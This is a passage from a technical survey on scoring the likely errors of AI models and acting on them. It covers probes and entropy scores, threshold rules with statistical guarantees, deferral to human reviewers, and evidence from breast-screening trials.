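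The cost test also shows that a probe trained on very few labels can do worse than a score that needs none. The test used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which left about 60 for training. SAPLMA, the probe, had an average AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.77 for perplexity, which needs no labels. These exact values are unreliable because each small test had only about 20 answers. On the full versions of the same datasets, SAPLMA averaged 0.72 and perplexity 0.67.

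### Why entropy can miss a strict target

In March 2026 Phillips and colleagues tested whether entropy-based scores could meet strict error targets. They used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). They also trained a correctness probe, which was a logistic regression on the activations just before the answer. A second logistic regression combined the probe's output with an entropy-based score.

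The main problem was errors that the model repeated across samples. Many of Qwen3 4B's answers on TriviaQA had a semantic entropy of 0, and some of them were wrong. If 400 answers have an entropy of 0 and 60 of them are wrong, even the strictest threshold that accepts any answers gives an error rate of 15%. On BioASQ, entropy-based scores for Ministral 8B could not bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly everything. Adding the probe lowered this limit. It also reduced the target calibration error from 0.187 to 0.070 for average token probability, and from 0.071 to 0.061 for semantic entropy.

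The results on TriviaQA show how much the benefit depends on the model and the metric.

| Model | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, probe | AUROC, both | TCE, semantic entropy | TCE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.215 | 0.057 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.036 | 0.029 |

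The combination ranked answers better for Qwen3 but missed its targets by more, while the opposite happened for Ministral. An operator who wanted to meet a stated error rate but looked only at AUROC would have chosen wrongly for both models.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe generally helps, with semantic entropy on MedicalQA as the clearest exception. Their full results support this mainly for the scores that take less compute. The probe raised the AUROC of average token probability in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, that of an entropy probe in 9, and that of full semantic entropy in only 5. Many of these differences are within the margin of error because each test set had just 150 questions.

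The way the combination was trained may have hurt its performance. The second regression learned from the probe's predictions on the probe's own training questions, so it may have given the probe too much weight. Using separate labelled questions for this step would avoid the problem.

On MedicalQA the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, so most scores could not meet error targets of 5% to 30%. Ministral's semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.772 there, and adding a weak probe lowered it to 0.628. For Gemma, six of the seven methods had the same TCE of 0.657, which is close to the value the researchers' rule assigns to a system that accepts no answers at any target.

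### Combining signals

Two signals are worth combining if they miss different errors, but the gain is usually smaller than the difference between their errors suggests. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) compared activations with three weaker signals from inside a model. Each weaker signal was right on a third to a half of the cases that activations got wrong, but combining signals added only 0.016 to 0.021 to the AUROC on unfamiliar sets of simple factual questions. The gain was small because it isn't known in advance which signal is right about a particular answer. The best combination used three of the four signals, and adding the fourth did not help.

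Combining signals also protects against choosing the wrong one. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), P(True) had an AUROC of 0.895 on GPT-4.1's answers to science questions but only 0.632 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Semantic entropy scored 0.625 and 0.754. A random forest, which averages many decision trees fitted to labelled answers, reached 0.906 and 0.779. It was only slightly better than the best single score on each set, but it worked well on both.

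Methods that need only the model's text can be combined too. Wang and Zhang compared 24 of them and found that those combining several signals did well under most conditions, although no method was always best. Before adding a second signal, an operator should check whether it ranks answers differently from the first. Agnimo and colleagues found that some of the stronger scores ranked answers almost identically despite very different costs.

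### Choosing a signal

The sensible baseline is the score that is easiest to obtain, which is the class probability for a classifier and perplexity for a language model that provides token probabilities. A signal that is harder to obtain should outperform this baseline on the operator's own cases, at the error rate the operator needs. All the options below require labelled cases to set a threshold and measure the result, so the third column lists only the extra data needed for training.

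| Signal | Access needed | Extra data for training | Cost per answer | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class or token probabilities | Output probabilities | None | Almost none | A first baseline for any task |
| Stated confidence | Text | None | A few extra tokens | Services that return only text, after a check on the operator's own cases |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | None | One extra pass | Tasks where the model judges answers better than it produces them |
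| Agreement between samples | Text | None | Five to ten extra answers, plus comparisons | Short factual answers on which the model guesses |
| Entropy probe | Activations | Sampled answers, but no correctness labels | Almost none | High volumes with few labels |
| Correctness probe | Activations | A few hundred labelled answers from the same task | Almost none | Familiar tasks, including errors the model repeats |
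| Assessor | Input and past results | Thousands of results, or about 100 with a shared assessor | One small model, before the answer | Redirecting requests before the model answers |
| Verifier | Text and a second model or program | Usually none | One or more extra calls | Answers that are easier to check than to produce |
| Combined score | That of each signal used | A few hundred labelled answers, separate from those used to train a probe | The sum of the signals used | Varied tasks on which no single signal is reliable |

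## Setting the threshold

An error score affects what users see only after the operator sets a threshold above which the system withholds answers. The operator can set it by comparing the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of withholding one, which requires calibrated probabilities, or by choosing a target error rate, which requires labelled cases. The operator can also base it on how many cases reviewers can handle, which requires only that the score rank answers well by how likely they are to be wrong.

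### Choosing by cost

Suppose a wrong answer costs the operator $50 and a review costs $4. Letting through an answer that has a probability p of being wrong costs 50p dollars on average. Withholding it costs $4 whether or not it is wrong, assuming that the reviewer corrects every mistake. Withholding is therefore cheaper when 50p is more than 4, or when p is above 8%. In general, the system should withhold an answer when:

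probability of an error > cost of withholding / cost of an error

This is Chow's rule stated in terms of losses. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) proves that if a model's confidence is calibrated, no other rule based on that confidence has a lower average loss.

The costs can differ from one input to the next, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that allows for this. If a lawyer has to review legal questions at $20 each and an error still costs $50, the threshold for those questions is 40%. If an error costs $2,000 instead, the threshold is 1%.

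The rule compares the error score with a ratio of costs, so the score has to be a true probability. Suppose a group of answers has a score of 5% but 12% of them are wrong. The system accepts them without review at an average cost of $6 each, although a review would have cost $4. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others, who found that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probabilities are far off and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

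*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the estimated probabilities only need to be on the correct side of the threshold. If the system accepts answers above 80% confidence, accepting an answer is the right decision whether its true probability of being correct is 88% or 96%.

Calibration near the threshold is hardest when errors are very expensive. If an error costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the threshold is an error probability of 0.1%. Brom and Weigang tested Jev 1.13, a commercial model that chooses among options supplied by the caller and returns probabilities rounded to two decimals. It gave one option a probability of 1.00 in about three quarters of its answers. An operator can't apply a 0.1% threshold to these scores, because error probabilities of 0.4% and 0.01% both produce a score of 1.00.

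An operator without calibrated probabilities can compute the total cost of each candidate threshold on labelled cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 50 errors, accepting every answer costs $2,500. A threshold that withholds 230 answers and misses 10 errors costs $920 + $500 = $1,420. A higher threshold on the same error predictor withholds 150 answers and misses about 15 errors. It costs $1,350, so it is the better choice.

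### Choosing by capacity

Suppose reviewers can handle 300 of 10,000 requests a day. If users can wait, the operator can sort the day's requests and send reviewers the 300 with the highest error scores. If answers must go out immediately, the operator can set the threshold at the score that 3% of recent inputs exceeded. This requires no labels, so the operator can use as many recent scores as the system has stored.

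The number of stored scores matters because the threshold varies with the sample. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that chooses the 970th lowest of 999 scores in this case. A new input then falls at or below the threshold with a probability between 97.0% and 97.1%. That probability is an average over all the samples the operator might have drawn. With one particular sample of 999, the system could easily flag 250 or 350 requests a day instead of 300. With 100,000 scores, the typical deviation falls to about 5 requests, although the number flagged still varies from day to day.

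*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) also limits rejection rates directly, for use when the costs are unknown. But a capacity limit doesn't determine how many errors get through. To find out whether the capacity is right, the operator can label some of the answers just below the threshold. If 20% of them are wrong, one more $4 review would prevent $10 of harm on average, so hiring another reviewer would pay. If 2% are wrong, the extra review would prevent only $1 of harm.

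### Why the observed error rate is not enough

Many operators start from a target, such as at most 5% of accepted answers being wrong. The naive method lowers the confidence threshold as long as the error rate on the calibration set stays within the target. Suppose the 600 most confident calibration cases include 24 errors, or 4%. The true error rate could still exceed the target, because even if it were 5%, a sample of 600 would contain 24 or fewer errors about 15% of the time.

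The operator should use an upper confidence bound instead. For k errors in m accepted cases, the bound is the value of b that solves:

Σ C(m, j) b^j (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ, summing over j from 0 to k

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is too low. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. With δ = 5%, the bound for 24 errors in 600 cases is about 5.6%, so this threshold fails. For 14 errors in 500 cases it is about 4.3%, so a stricter threshold, which accepts only those 500 cases, passes. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

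The naive method fails often because it stops where the observed rate just meets the target. The true rate is then close to the target and about as likely to be above it as below. Brom and Weigang repeated the calibration at least 2,000 times in each of 190 evaluations. Thresholds chosen by the observed rate missed their target too often in 147 of the 190 evaluations. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, June 2026) simulated calibration sets of 200 cases with a 5% target. With the naive threshold, the true rate exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how often the model was wrong, while with thresholds based on upper bounds it never did.

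### Correcting for many thresholds

A bound with δ = 5% is valid for one threshold that the operator chose beforehand. If the operator tries 20 thresholds and picks one that passes, each had its own chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false pass could reach 64%. The chance is lower in practice because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same cases, but it can still be well above 5%.

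The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test uses δ = 0.25%. If a threshold accepts 500 calibration cases and the target error rate is 5%, the correction lowers the maximum number of errors allowed from 16 to 11, so the threshold with 14 errors would no longer pass.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a more efficient alternative called fixed-sequence testing. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, relaxes it one step at a time and stops at the first failure. Every test can use the full 5%, because the procedure can choose a threshold that misses the target only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The operator must fix the order before looking at the labels. With a 5% target, the sequence should start at a threshold that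 accepts at least 59 calibration cases, since a threshold that accepts fewer can't pass even without errors.

Learn then Test is the general method of testing each threshold as a hypothesis, with either correction. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration set, every threshold that passes meets the target, so the operator can choose freely among them. The guarantee requires the calibration cases and live inputs to be independent draws from the same source. In Brom and Weigang's 190 evaluations, Learn then Test never missed its target more often than the guarantee allows.

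A search can also continue after a threshold fails and keep the most lenient one that passes. Brom and Weigang tested such a rule, with a slightly different bound. It accepted more answers than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none, but it has no guarantee of its own. An operator can run both searches on the same cases. If the chosen thresholds differ, the more lenient one may have passed by luck.

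The choice of bound also affects how many calibration cases are needed. Zhou and Wang compared the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact, with Hoeffding's, a simpler formula that also works for losses other than right or wrong. With 200 calibration cases, a correction for 200 thresholds and an overall δ of 10%, the Clopper–Pearson bound could certify a 5% error rate from 149 accepted cases without an error, while Hoeffding's needed 1,520. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (March 2026) reports that, with 134 calibration cases, bounds of the Hoeffding type added 9 to 16 percentage points to the observed error rate, which leaves little or no room for observed errors under a 10% target.

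A buyer who wants to disprove a vendor's claim faces the reverse problem. If the vendor claims that some permitted setting answers 90% of inputs with at most 10% errors, the buyer has to show that every such setting fails. Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, show that the buyer needs no correction for this, since a true claim has at least one good setting and that setting is unlikely to fail its own test. But the number of labels needed grows with the vendor's freedom. If the vendor may accept scores in up to K separate intervals, it is roughly proportional to:

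K × (1 − κ) / (κ × γ²)

Here κ is the claimed coverage and γ is the gap between the true and claimed error rates. More labels are needed because the best-looking of many settings tends to look better than it is. Fewer are needed when the claimed coverage is high. In simulations with four intervals, refuting a claim at 50% coverage took 4.4 times as many labels as at 90%.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm

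Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm reduces the correction by trying only a few thresholds. It works with any confidence score and m calibration cases.

1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the middle case, then count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute the upper bound on the error rate, using δ divided by the number of search steps, which is log₂ m rounded up.
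4. If the bound is below the target, move halfway towards the most lenient threshold still in the search. Otherwise, move halfway towards the strictest.
5. Repeat until the steps run out, then return the last threshold and its bound.

The ImageNet experiment used about 25,000 calibration cases, so the search took 15 steps. The overall δ of 0.1% was divided among them, so each step had about 0.007%. The 2% guarantee described earlier was for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the model's top five. On separate test photographs, 1.89% of the accepted answers were wrong. When only the top label counted, coverage at the 2% target fell from almost 60% to 25.9%. With a 5% target, it was 48.8%.

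The search assumes that a stricter threshold has a lower error rate, which isn't always true. If the ten most confident answers include one error and the next ten include none, relaxing the threshold cuts the error rate from 10% to 5%. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) points out that the search may therefore miss a threshold that meets the target. The bound it returns may be above the target, so the operator should check it. The proof also assumes that the operator chose each threshold in advance, although the search picks it using the same labels. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this problem because it tests thresholds in an order that doesn't depend on the labels.

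### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal methods compare a new input with the calibration cases. They assume only that the new input and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds if they are all drawn at random from the same traffic. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) uses this assumption to bound the average of any loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

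Selective risk isn't such a loss, but the share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer is. The operator chooses the most lenient threshold that satisfies:

(accepted errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Here n is the size of the whole calibration set and α is the target. With 999 cases and a 5% target, the system can accept up to 49 errors. The added 1 allows for the next input being an error, and it has little effect when n is large.

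This guarantee is weaker than that of Learn then Test in two ways. It holds on average over calibration sets and new inputs, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so the error rate with a threshold from one calibration set may exceed the target. It also counts errors as a share of all inputs, including those the system doesn't answer. If the system answers half of all inputs and 5% of all inputs get a wrong answer, 10% of its answers are wrong.

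Conformal risk control can fail badly when the loss sometimes rises as the threshold gets stricter. One remedy is to replace the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system much more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (April 2026) compares such remedies. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (February 2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning that adding or removing one calibration case barely changes the result. This could extend the method to other losses.

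Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, aim to bound the average error rate among accepted answers directly. Their rule accepts a threshold if:

accepted errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted cases

With a 5% target, the method would accept the threshold with 24 errors in 600 cases, which fails under the upper bound. On trivia questions with the same target, it accepted 72% of Qwen2.5 14B's right answers, compared with 62% for a rule based on the Clopper–Pearson bound. Over 500 random splits of the data, the average error rate stayed below the target wherever the method found a usable threshold. The average was often only just below the target, as with Qwen2.5 3B's 9.9% for a target of 10%, so many individual splits probably exceeded the target.

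A simple case contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that exchangeability is enough for their guarantee. Suppose the error score is unrelated to whether an answer is wrong, and 10% of answers are wrong. Then 10% of the accepted answers are wrong at any threshold. With a 5% target, the LEC rule should accept nothing, yet it will accept some answers whenever the 20 calibration cases with the lowest scores include no errors, which has a 12% chance. Learn then Test can also pass a threshold by luck here, but in at most 5% of calibration sets, as its guarantee allows. The LEC rule is therefore riskiest when the error score is weak and the target is strict.

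The table compares the rules for a calibration set of 1,000 cases and a threshold that accepts 500 of them. The target is 5%, and δ is also 5% for the rules that use it.

| Rule | Most errors allowed among the 500 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 49 | On average, at most 5% of all inputs get a wrong answer |
| Observed error rate | 25 | None |
| LEC | 24 | On average, at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong, but not for every error score |
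| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | 16 | With 95% probability, at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv, 10 steps | 12 | The same, if stricter thresholds have lower error rates |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni with 20 thresholds | 11 | With 95% probability, at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong |

Fixed-sequence testing is the best default for an operator who has promised a customer a certain error rate, because it limits the chance that the chosen threshold will produce a higher error rate.

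### Conformal abstention for language models

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues applied conformal risk control to Gemini Pro. The system generates a main answer and ten further samples, and the model judges how many of them match the main answer. If too few match, the system replies "I don't know". The method bounds the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, on average over calibration sets. The researchers also tested upper bounds that hold with high probability.

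The guarantee applies to errors as the grader defines them. On a set of questions with some long answers, the researchers hand-checked 100 answers and found that a word-overlap grader made 45 mistakes. They switched to a language-model grader and set it so that it made 4. To be safe, they allow for a true error rate up to 5 percentage points above the measured one. An operator who sets a 5% target with this grader should therefore be prepared for a true error rate of up to 10%.

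Xu and colleagues argue that the error rate among accepted answers is more useful, since anyone can see whether the system answered. Their April 2026 method sets the share of questions to answer, then uses Bayes' rule to derive a lower bound on the accuracy of those answers. Suppose the model is right on 70% of questions and the threshold keeps 80% of those right answers. If the system answers 60% of all questions, then 0.8 × 0.7 / 0.6, or about 93%, of the accepted answers are right. The published bound also includes a small correction for sample size.

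The derivation treats the accuracy measured on the calibration set as the true accuracy, so the bound could be too optimistic when there are few calibration cases. In experiments on six datasets, an average of 25% of accepted answers were wrong, which was still the best result among the methods compared. A formal guarantee therefore doesn't imply a low error rate.

### Limits of the guarantees

All these guarantees describe the accepted answers as a group. Suppose a system accepts 900 general answers with 18 errors and 100 legal answers with 22. Its overall error rate is 4%, which meets a 5% target, but 22% of the legal answers are wrong. The guarantees also don't give the probability that any single answer is wrong.

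Zhou and Wang found differences of this kind in a detector of AI-generated images. They set one threshold, with a target of 20%, for all images. Among accepted images, the rate of undetected fakes was at most 2% for two image generators and between 23% and 30% for two others.

An operator who needs a guarantee for each subgroup has to test each one separately. For a 5% target error rate and 95% confidence in ten groups at once, each group needs at least 104 accepted calibration cases without an error, compared with 59 for a single group.

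Live inputs also have to resemble the calibration set. Brom and Weigang tested their thresholds on about 6,000 items from outside the original sample, and the rules based on bounds, including Learn then Test, missed their targets in two of six cases. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (July 2026) therefore warns against quoting a certified error rate without the assumption that live inputs are exchangeable with the calibration data. Some methods, such as the one in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), adjust the threshold as feedback arrives instead of relying on a fixed calibration set.

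A system can also meet its error target by abstaining on almost every input. In Zhou and Wang's simulation of a model that was wrong 10% of the time, the model answered 55% of inputs when the Clopper–Pearson rule set the threshold for a 10% target, but only 0.8% for a 5% target. The small calibration set and the correction for 200 thresholds were partly responsible, so the model would probably have answered more inputs with fixed-sequence testing.

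More labels can't resolve the ambiguity described earlier, where only one of two patients with identical test results is ill. Brom and Weigang prove that the accuracy of accepted answers can't exceed what the best possible model could achieve on the same inputs. If the best possible diagnosis for each record is right at most 90% of the time, no threshold can bring the error rate on accepted answers below 10%. The operator can collect more information about each patient or ask a less specific question, such as whether the patient needs urgent care.

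## Acting on a flagged input

The cost rule so far assumes that a reviewer corrects every mistake and that review is the only alternative to answering. In practice, reviewers make mistakes, and a system can also refuse, warn the user, ask a question, try again, pass the request to a stronger model or, if it controls a machine, put the machine in a safe state.

### When a response is worth its cost

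Let L be the cost of a wrong answer and p the probability that the current answer is wrong. A response costs c, including the cost of any delay, and leaves a probability q that the result is still wrong. It beats simply answering when:

L × (p − q) > c

The earlier example, with $50 for an error and $4 for a review, had a threshold of 8% because it assumed that the reviewer never errs (q = 0). If the reviewer errs on 5% of the cases passed on, each review also adds 0.05 × $50 = $2.50 in expected error costs, and the threshold rises to 13%.

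An operator has to measure the reviewer's error rate on flagged cases, because these are often hard for people too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, some of which showed an animal. Individual volunteers had labelled about 96% of ordinary photographs correctly. The researchers then recruited 198 people to label only photographs that an AI had deferred, and they got about 60% right. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had chosen photographs so that the AI was wrong on half. If a reviewer errs on 40% of flagged cases, the threshold in the example would be 48%.

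The table compares five responses using invented costs, assuming that a retry corrects 10% of errors, a stronger model corrects 40%, and a refusal costs $10 in lost business.

| Response | Typical delay | Cost of the response | Expected total if p is 10% | Expected total if p is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer anyway | None | $0 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Retry | Seconds | $0.05 | $4.55 | $13.55 |
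| Stronger model | Seconds | $0.20 | $3.20 | $9.20 |
| Human reviewer, 5% errors | Minutes to days | $4 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| Refuse | None | $10 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The stronger model is the best choice at an error score of 10%, and the reviewer is the best choice at 30%. Refusing makes sense here only if no reviewer is available and the answer is very doubtful. A system can therefore set several thresholds on one error score and use a more expensive response above each.

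### Warnings and questions

A warning adds almost no delay, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate, so it helps only if the user can check the answer or avoid relying on it. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested a language model that flags uncertain diagnoses. On 200 patient records, medical experts who used it were 10.7% better at recognising uncertain cases, but their diagnoses were hardly more accurate. The model's output had conflicted with 28 of the experts' 38 wrong initial diagnoses, so the experts had some warning of most of their errors.

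Asking the user to clarify takes an extra exchange and some patience. If a question has two equally likely readings with different answers, a system that picks one will answer wrongly at least half the time, so asking is usually worthwhile. Asking doesn't help if the question is clear but the model lacks the fact. Error scores tend to be too low for ambiguous questions, so the system needs a separate check for ambiguity.

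### More computation or a stronger model

Retrying the same model costs little, but it rarely corrects an error that the model makes every time. A different, stronger model is more likely to correct it. Suppose a small model costs $0.01 per request and a large one $0.20. If the system sends 20% of requests on to the large model, the average cost is $0.01 + 0.2 × $0.20 = $0.05, a quarter of the cost of always using the large model. Those requests take longer, because the user waits for both models. An assessor avoids part of this delay by choosing the model before either answers.

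Ruggieri and Pugnana describe one way to choose a model, which is to group labelled cases by similarity, record which model does best in each group, and send each new request to the best model for its group. *RPRA* instead has a small model predict, before answering, how a language-model judge would score its answer. Requests with low predicted scores can then go to another model. Large models predicted these scores well without preparation. Small ones needed either further training or a "report card" of their past results in the prompt, which improved their predictions by up to 55% on average.

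### Learning to defer

A reviewer may do no better than the model on the cases with the highest error scores, so learning to defer chooses cases by comparing the model's chance of error with the reviewer's. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of being wrong on case A and the reviewer has a 25% chance, while on case B the chances are 12% and 2%. Ranking by error score would send A to the reviewer and raise the chance of error. Sending B would lower it by 10 percentage points. If an error on B causes $50 of harm, the review prevents $5 of expected harm and costs $4.

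With g(x) equal to 1 when the model answers and 0 when the case goes to a person, the system minimises:

risk = E[model's loss × g(x) + person's loss × (1 − g(x))]

Ruggieri and Pugnana note that the person's loss can be above zero even when their answer is right, to account for the cost of asking. Training requires cases where the developer knows both the right answer and the person's decision. Because g(x) jumps between 0 and 1, developers can't easily optimise this risk directly, so they use a smoother substitute. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the method to Madras and others (2018) and extends it to several experts, each with their own costs.

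Some versions train the model and the deferral rule together, so that the model can specialise in the cases it won't defer. The rule can also use the model's uncertainty. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) applies this to diagnosing fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays. The system reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96 while deferring 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the same score without the uncertainty information.

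These methods usually assume that the reviewer is always available and that their accuracy stays constant. But a reviewer who needs three minutes per case can handle only 20 an hour. By a standard queueing formula, if 15 cases arrive per hour at random times, the average case takes 12 minutes from arrival to decision. At 19 per hour, it takes an hour. A threshold based only on the cost per review can therefore be too low once delay is included. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (late 2026) addresses congested experts, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (late 2026) addresses experts whose accuracy changes over time.

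### Medical simulations

CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, applies the same comparison to a diagnostic AI that the hospital can't modify. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis for each past case. For every score, CoDoC estimates whether the AI or the clinicians did better on cases with similar scores, and passes the scan to the clinicians if they did. It has to smooth these estimates across neighbouring scores because cancers are rare. The training set for British mammograms had 243 cancers in 12,169 cases.

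The researchers then simulated the system on past scans from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. In British screening, two people read each scan and a third may settle disagreements. Compared with that process, one setting of CoDoC raised the share of cancers caught from 67.6% to 71.0%, or about 14 more cancers, but it also raised false alarms from 3.9% to 4.9% of healthy women, or roughly 250 more women. Another setting cut false alarms to 3.1% without catching significantly fewer cancers. Overall, CoDoC reduced clinicians' reading work by 66%.

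On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC outperformed both the AI and the clinicians for three of five commercial AI systems. For the other two, no deferral rule based on the AI's score would have helped significantly.

Accuracy can also depend on whether the AI or the physician reads first. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared strategies for finding signs of a severe lung condition on X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the AI read first and passed uncertain scans to a physician, and 82.4% when the physician read first and passed uncertain scans to the AI. The AI alone reached 84.7% and physicians alone 80.8%. The margins of error overlap, so the AI-first strategy's advantage over the AI alone is uncertain.

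All these studies combine decisions that people and AI made separately. They assume that clinicians would decide the same way if they knew that the AI had deferred.

### Live breast screening

Breast screening provides the largest body of live evidence. In three recent trials, an AI's score determined how much human attention a scan received.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women. Radiologists still read every scan, but those who used the AI saw a "normal" tag on scans it rated low-risk. If they dismissed a scan it rated highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the researchers adjusted for the resulting differences between scans read with and without it.

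In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. In the AI-supported group, one radiologist read each scan the AI rated low-risk and two read each scan it rated high-risk, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. In the Spanish trial AITIC, radiologists did not read low-risk scans at all. They read only about a third of the scans, Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The table compares AI-supported screening with standard screening.

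| Trial | Design | Radiologists per low-risk scan | Reading workload | Cancers detected | Women recalled for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Live, not randomised | Two | Same number of readings | 6.7 vs 5.7 per 1,000 | 37.4 vs 38.3 per 1,000 |
| MASAI | Live, randomised | One | 44% lower | 29% more | 2.2% vs 2.0% (interim) |
| AITIC | Live | None | 63.6% lower | 7.3 vs 6.3 per 1,000 | 14.8% more |

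The MASAI workload and detection figures come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the interim recall rates from *Augmentation or erosion?*, and the AITIC results from the abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer.

MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it was randomised and also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Giving low-risk scans one reader instead of two therefore did not appear to increase the number of missed cancers. In AITIC, leaving low-risk scans unread saved more work, but recalls clearly rose. PRAIM also included a simulation, based on data from its live study, in which nobody read the scans tagged normal. Detection was still 16.7%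 higher than in standard screening.

These trials test whole workflows, in which the AI also pointed radiologists to suspicious areas, so the gains in detection don't show how well the AI's score predicts its errors.

### How people react when a model abstains

Bondi and colleagues tested whether people judge an input differently when told that an AI has deferred on it. Each participant labelled 80 photographs on which the AI had deferred, under four conditions. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% when the message said only that the AI had deferred. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult case. Accuracy was only about 59% when the message also included the AI's doubtful prediction.

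Seeing the prediction lowered people's accuracy most when the prediction was wrong. On those photographs, people who saw it without any mention of deferral were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. This is evidence against showing reviewers an answer the system has flagged, at least before they have formed their own view.

Abstentions had a less welcome effect on doctors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and the AI predicted each one separately. For one group, the system withheld the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you". The table shows the clinicians' treatment decisions for the conditions where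 the AI's prediction was, or would have been, withheld.

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. When the AI didn't mention a condition, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, especially if the AI named another condition. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. All participants saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness may also have contributed.

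The two experiments differ in subject, participants and how much the AI withheld, so an operator can't use either to predict what its own reviewers will do. The operator should measure their accuracy with the actual message on screen and use that figure for q in the cost rule.

### Safe states for vehicles and robots

A vehicle can't wait for a reviewer when a monitor detects a likely perception error. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman describe two standard responses. A vehicle at Level 3 automation hands control to a human, while one at Level 4 carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre by itself.

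*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) points out that handing control to a human is hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. A simpler controller is preferable if it doesn't depend on the faulty perception, but such controllers are hard to design for vehicles that rely on cameras. Sometimes the system can instead get better information by using a backup sensor or examining part of the scene at higher resolution. It could also give a less specific answer, such as "vehicle" when it can't tell a car from a truck. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi et al.) suggests checking GPS data or alerting the driver when the system is uncertain about a road sign.

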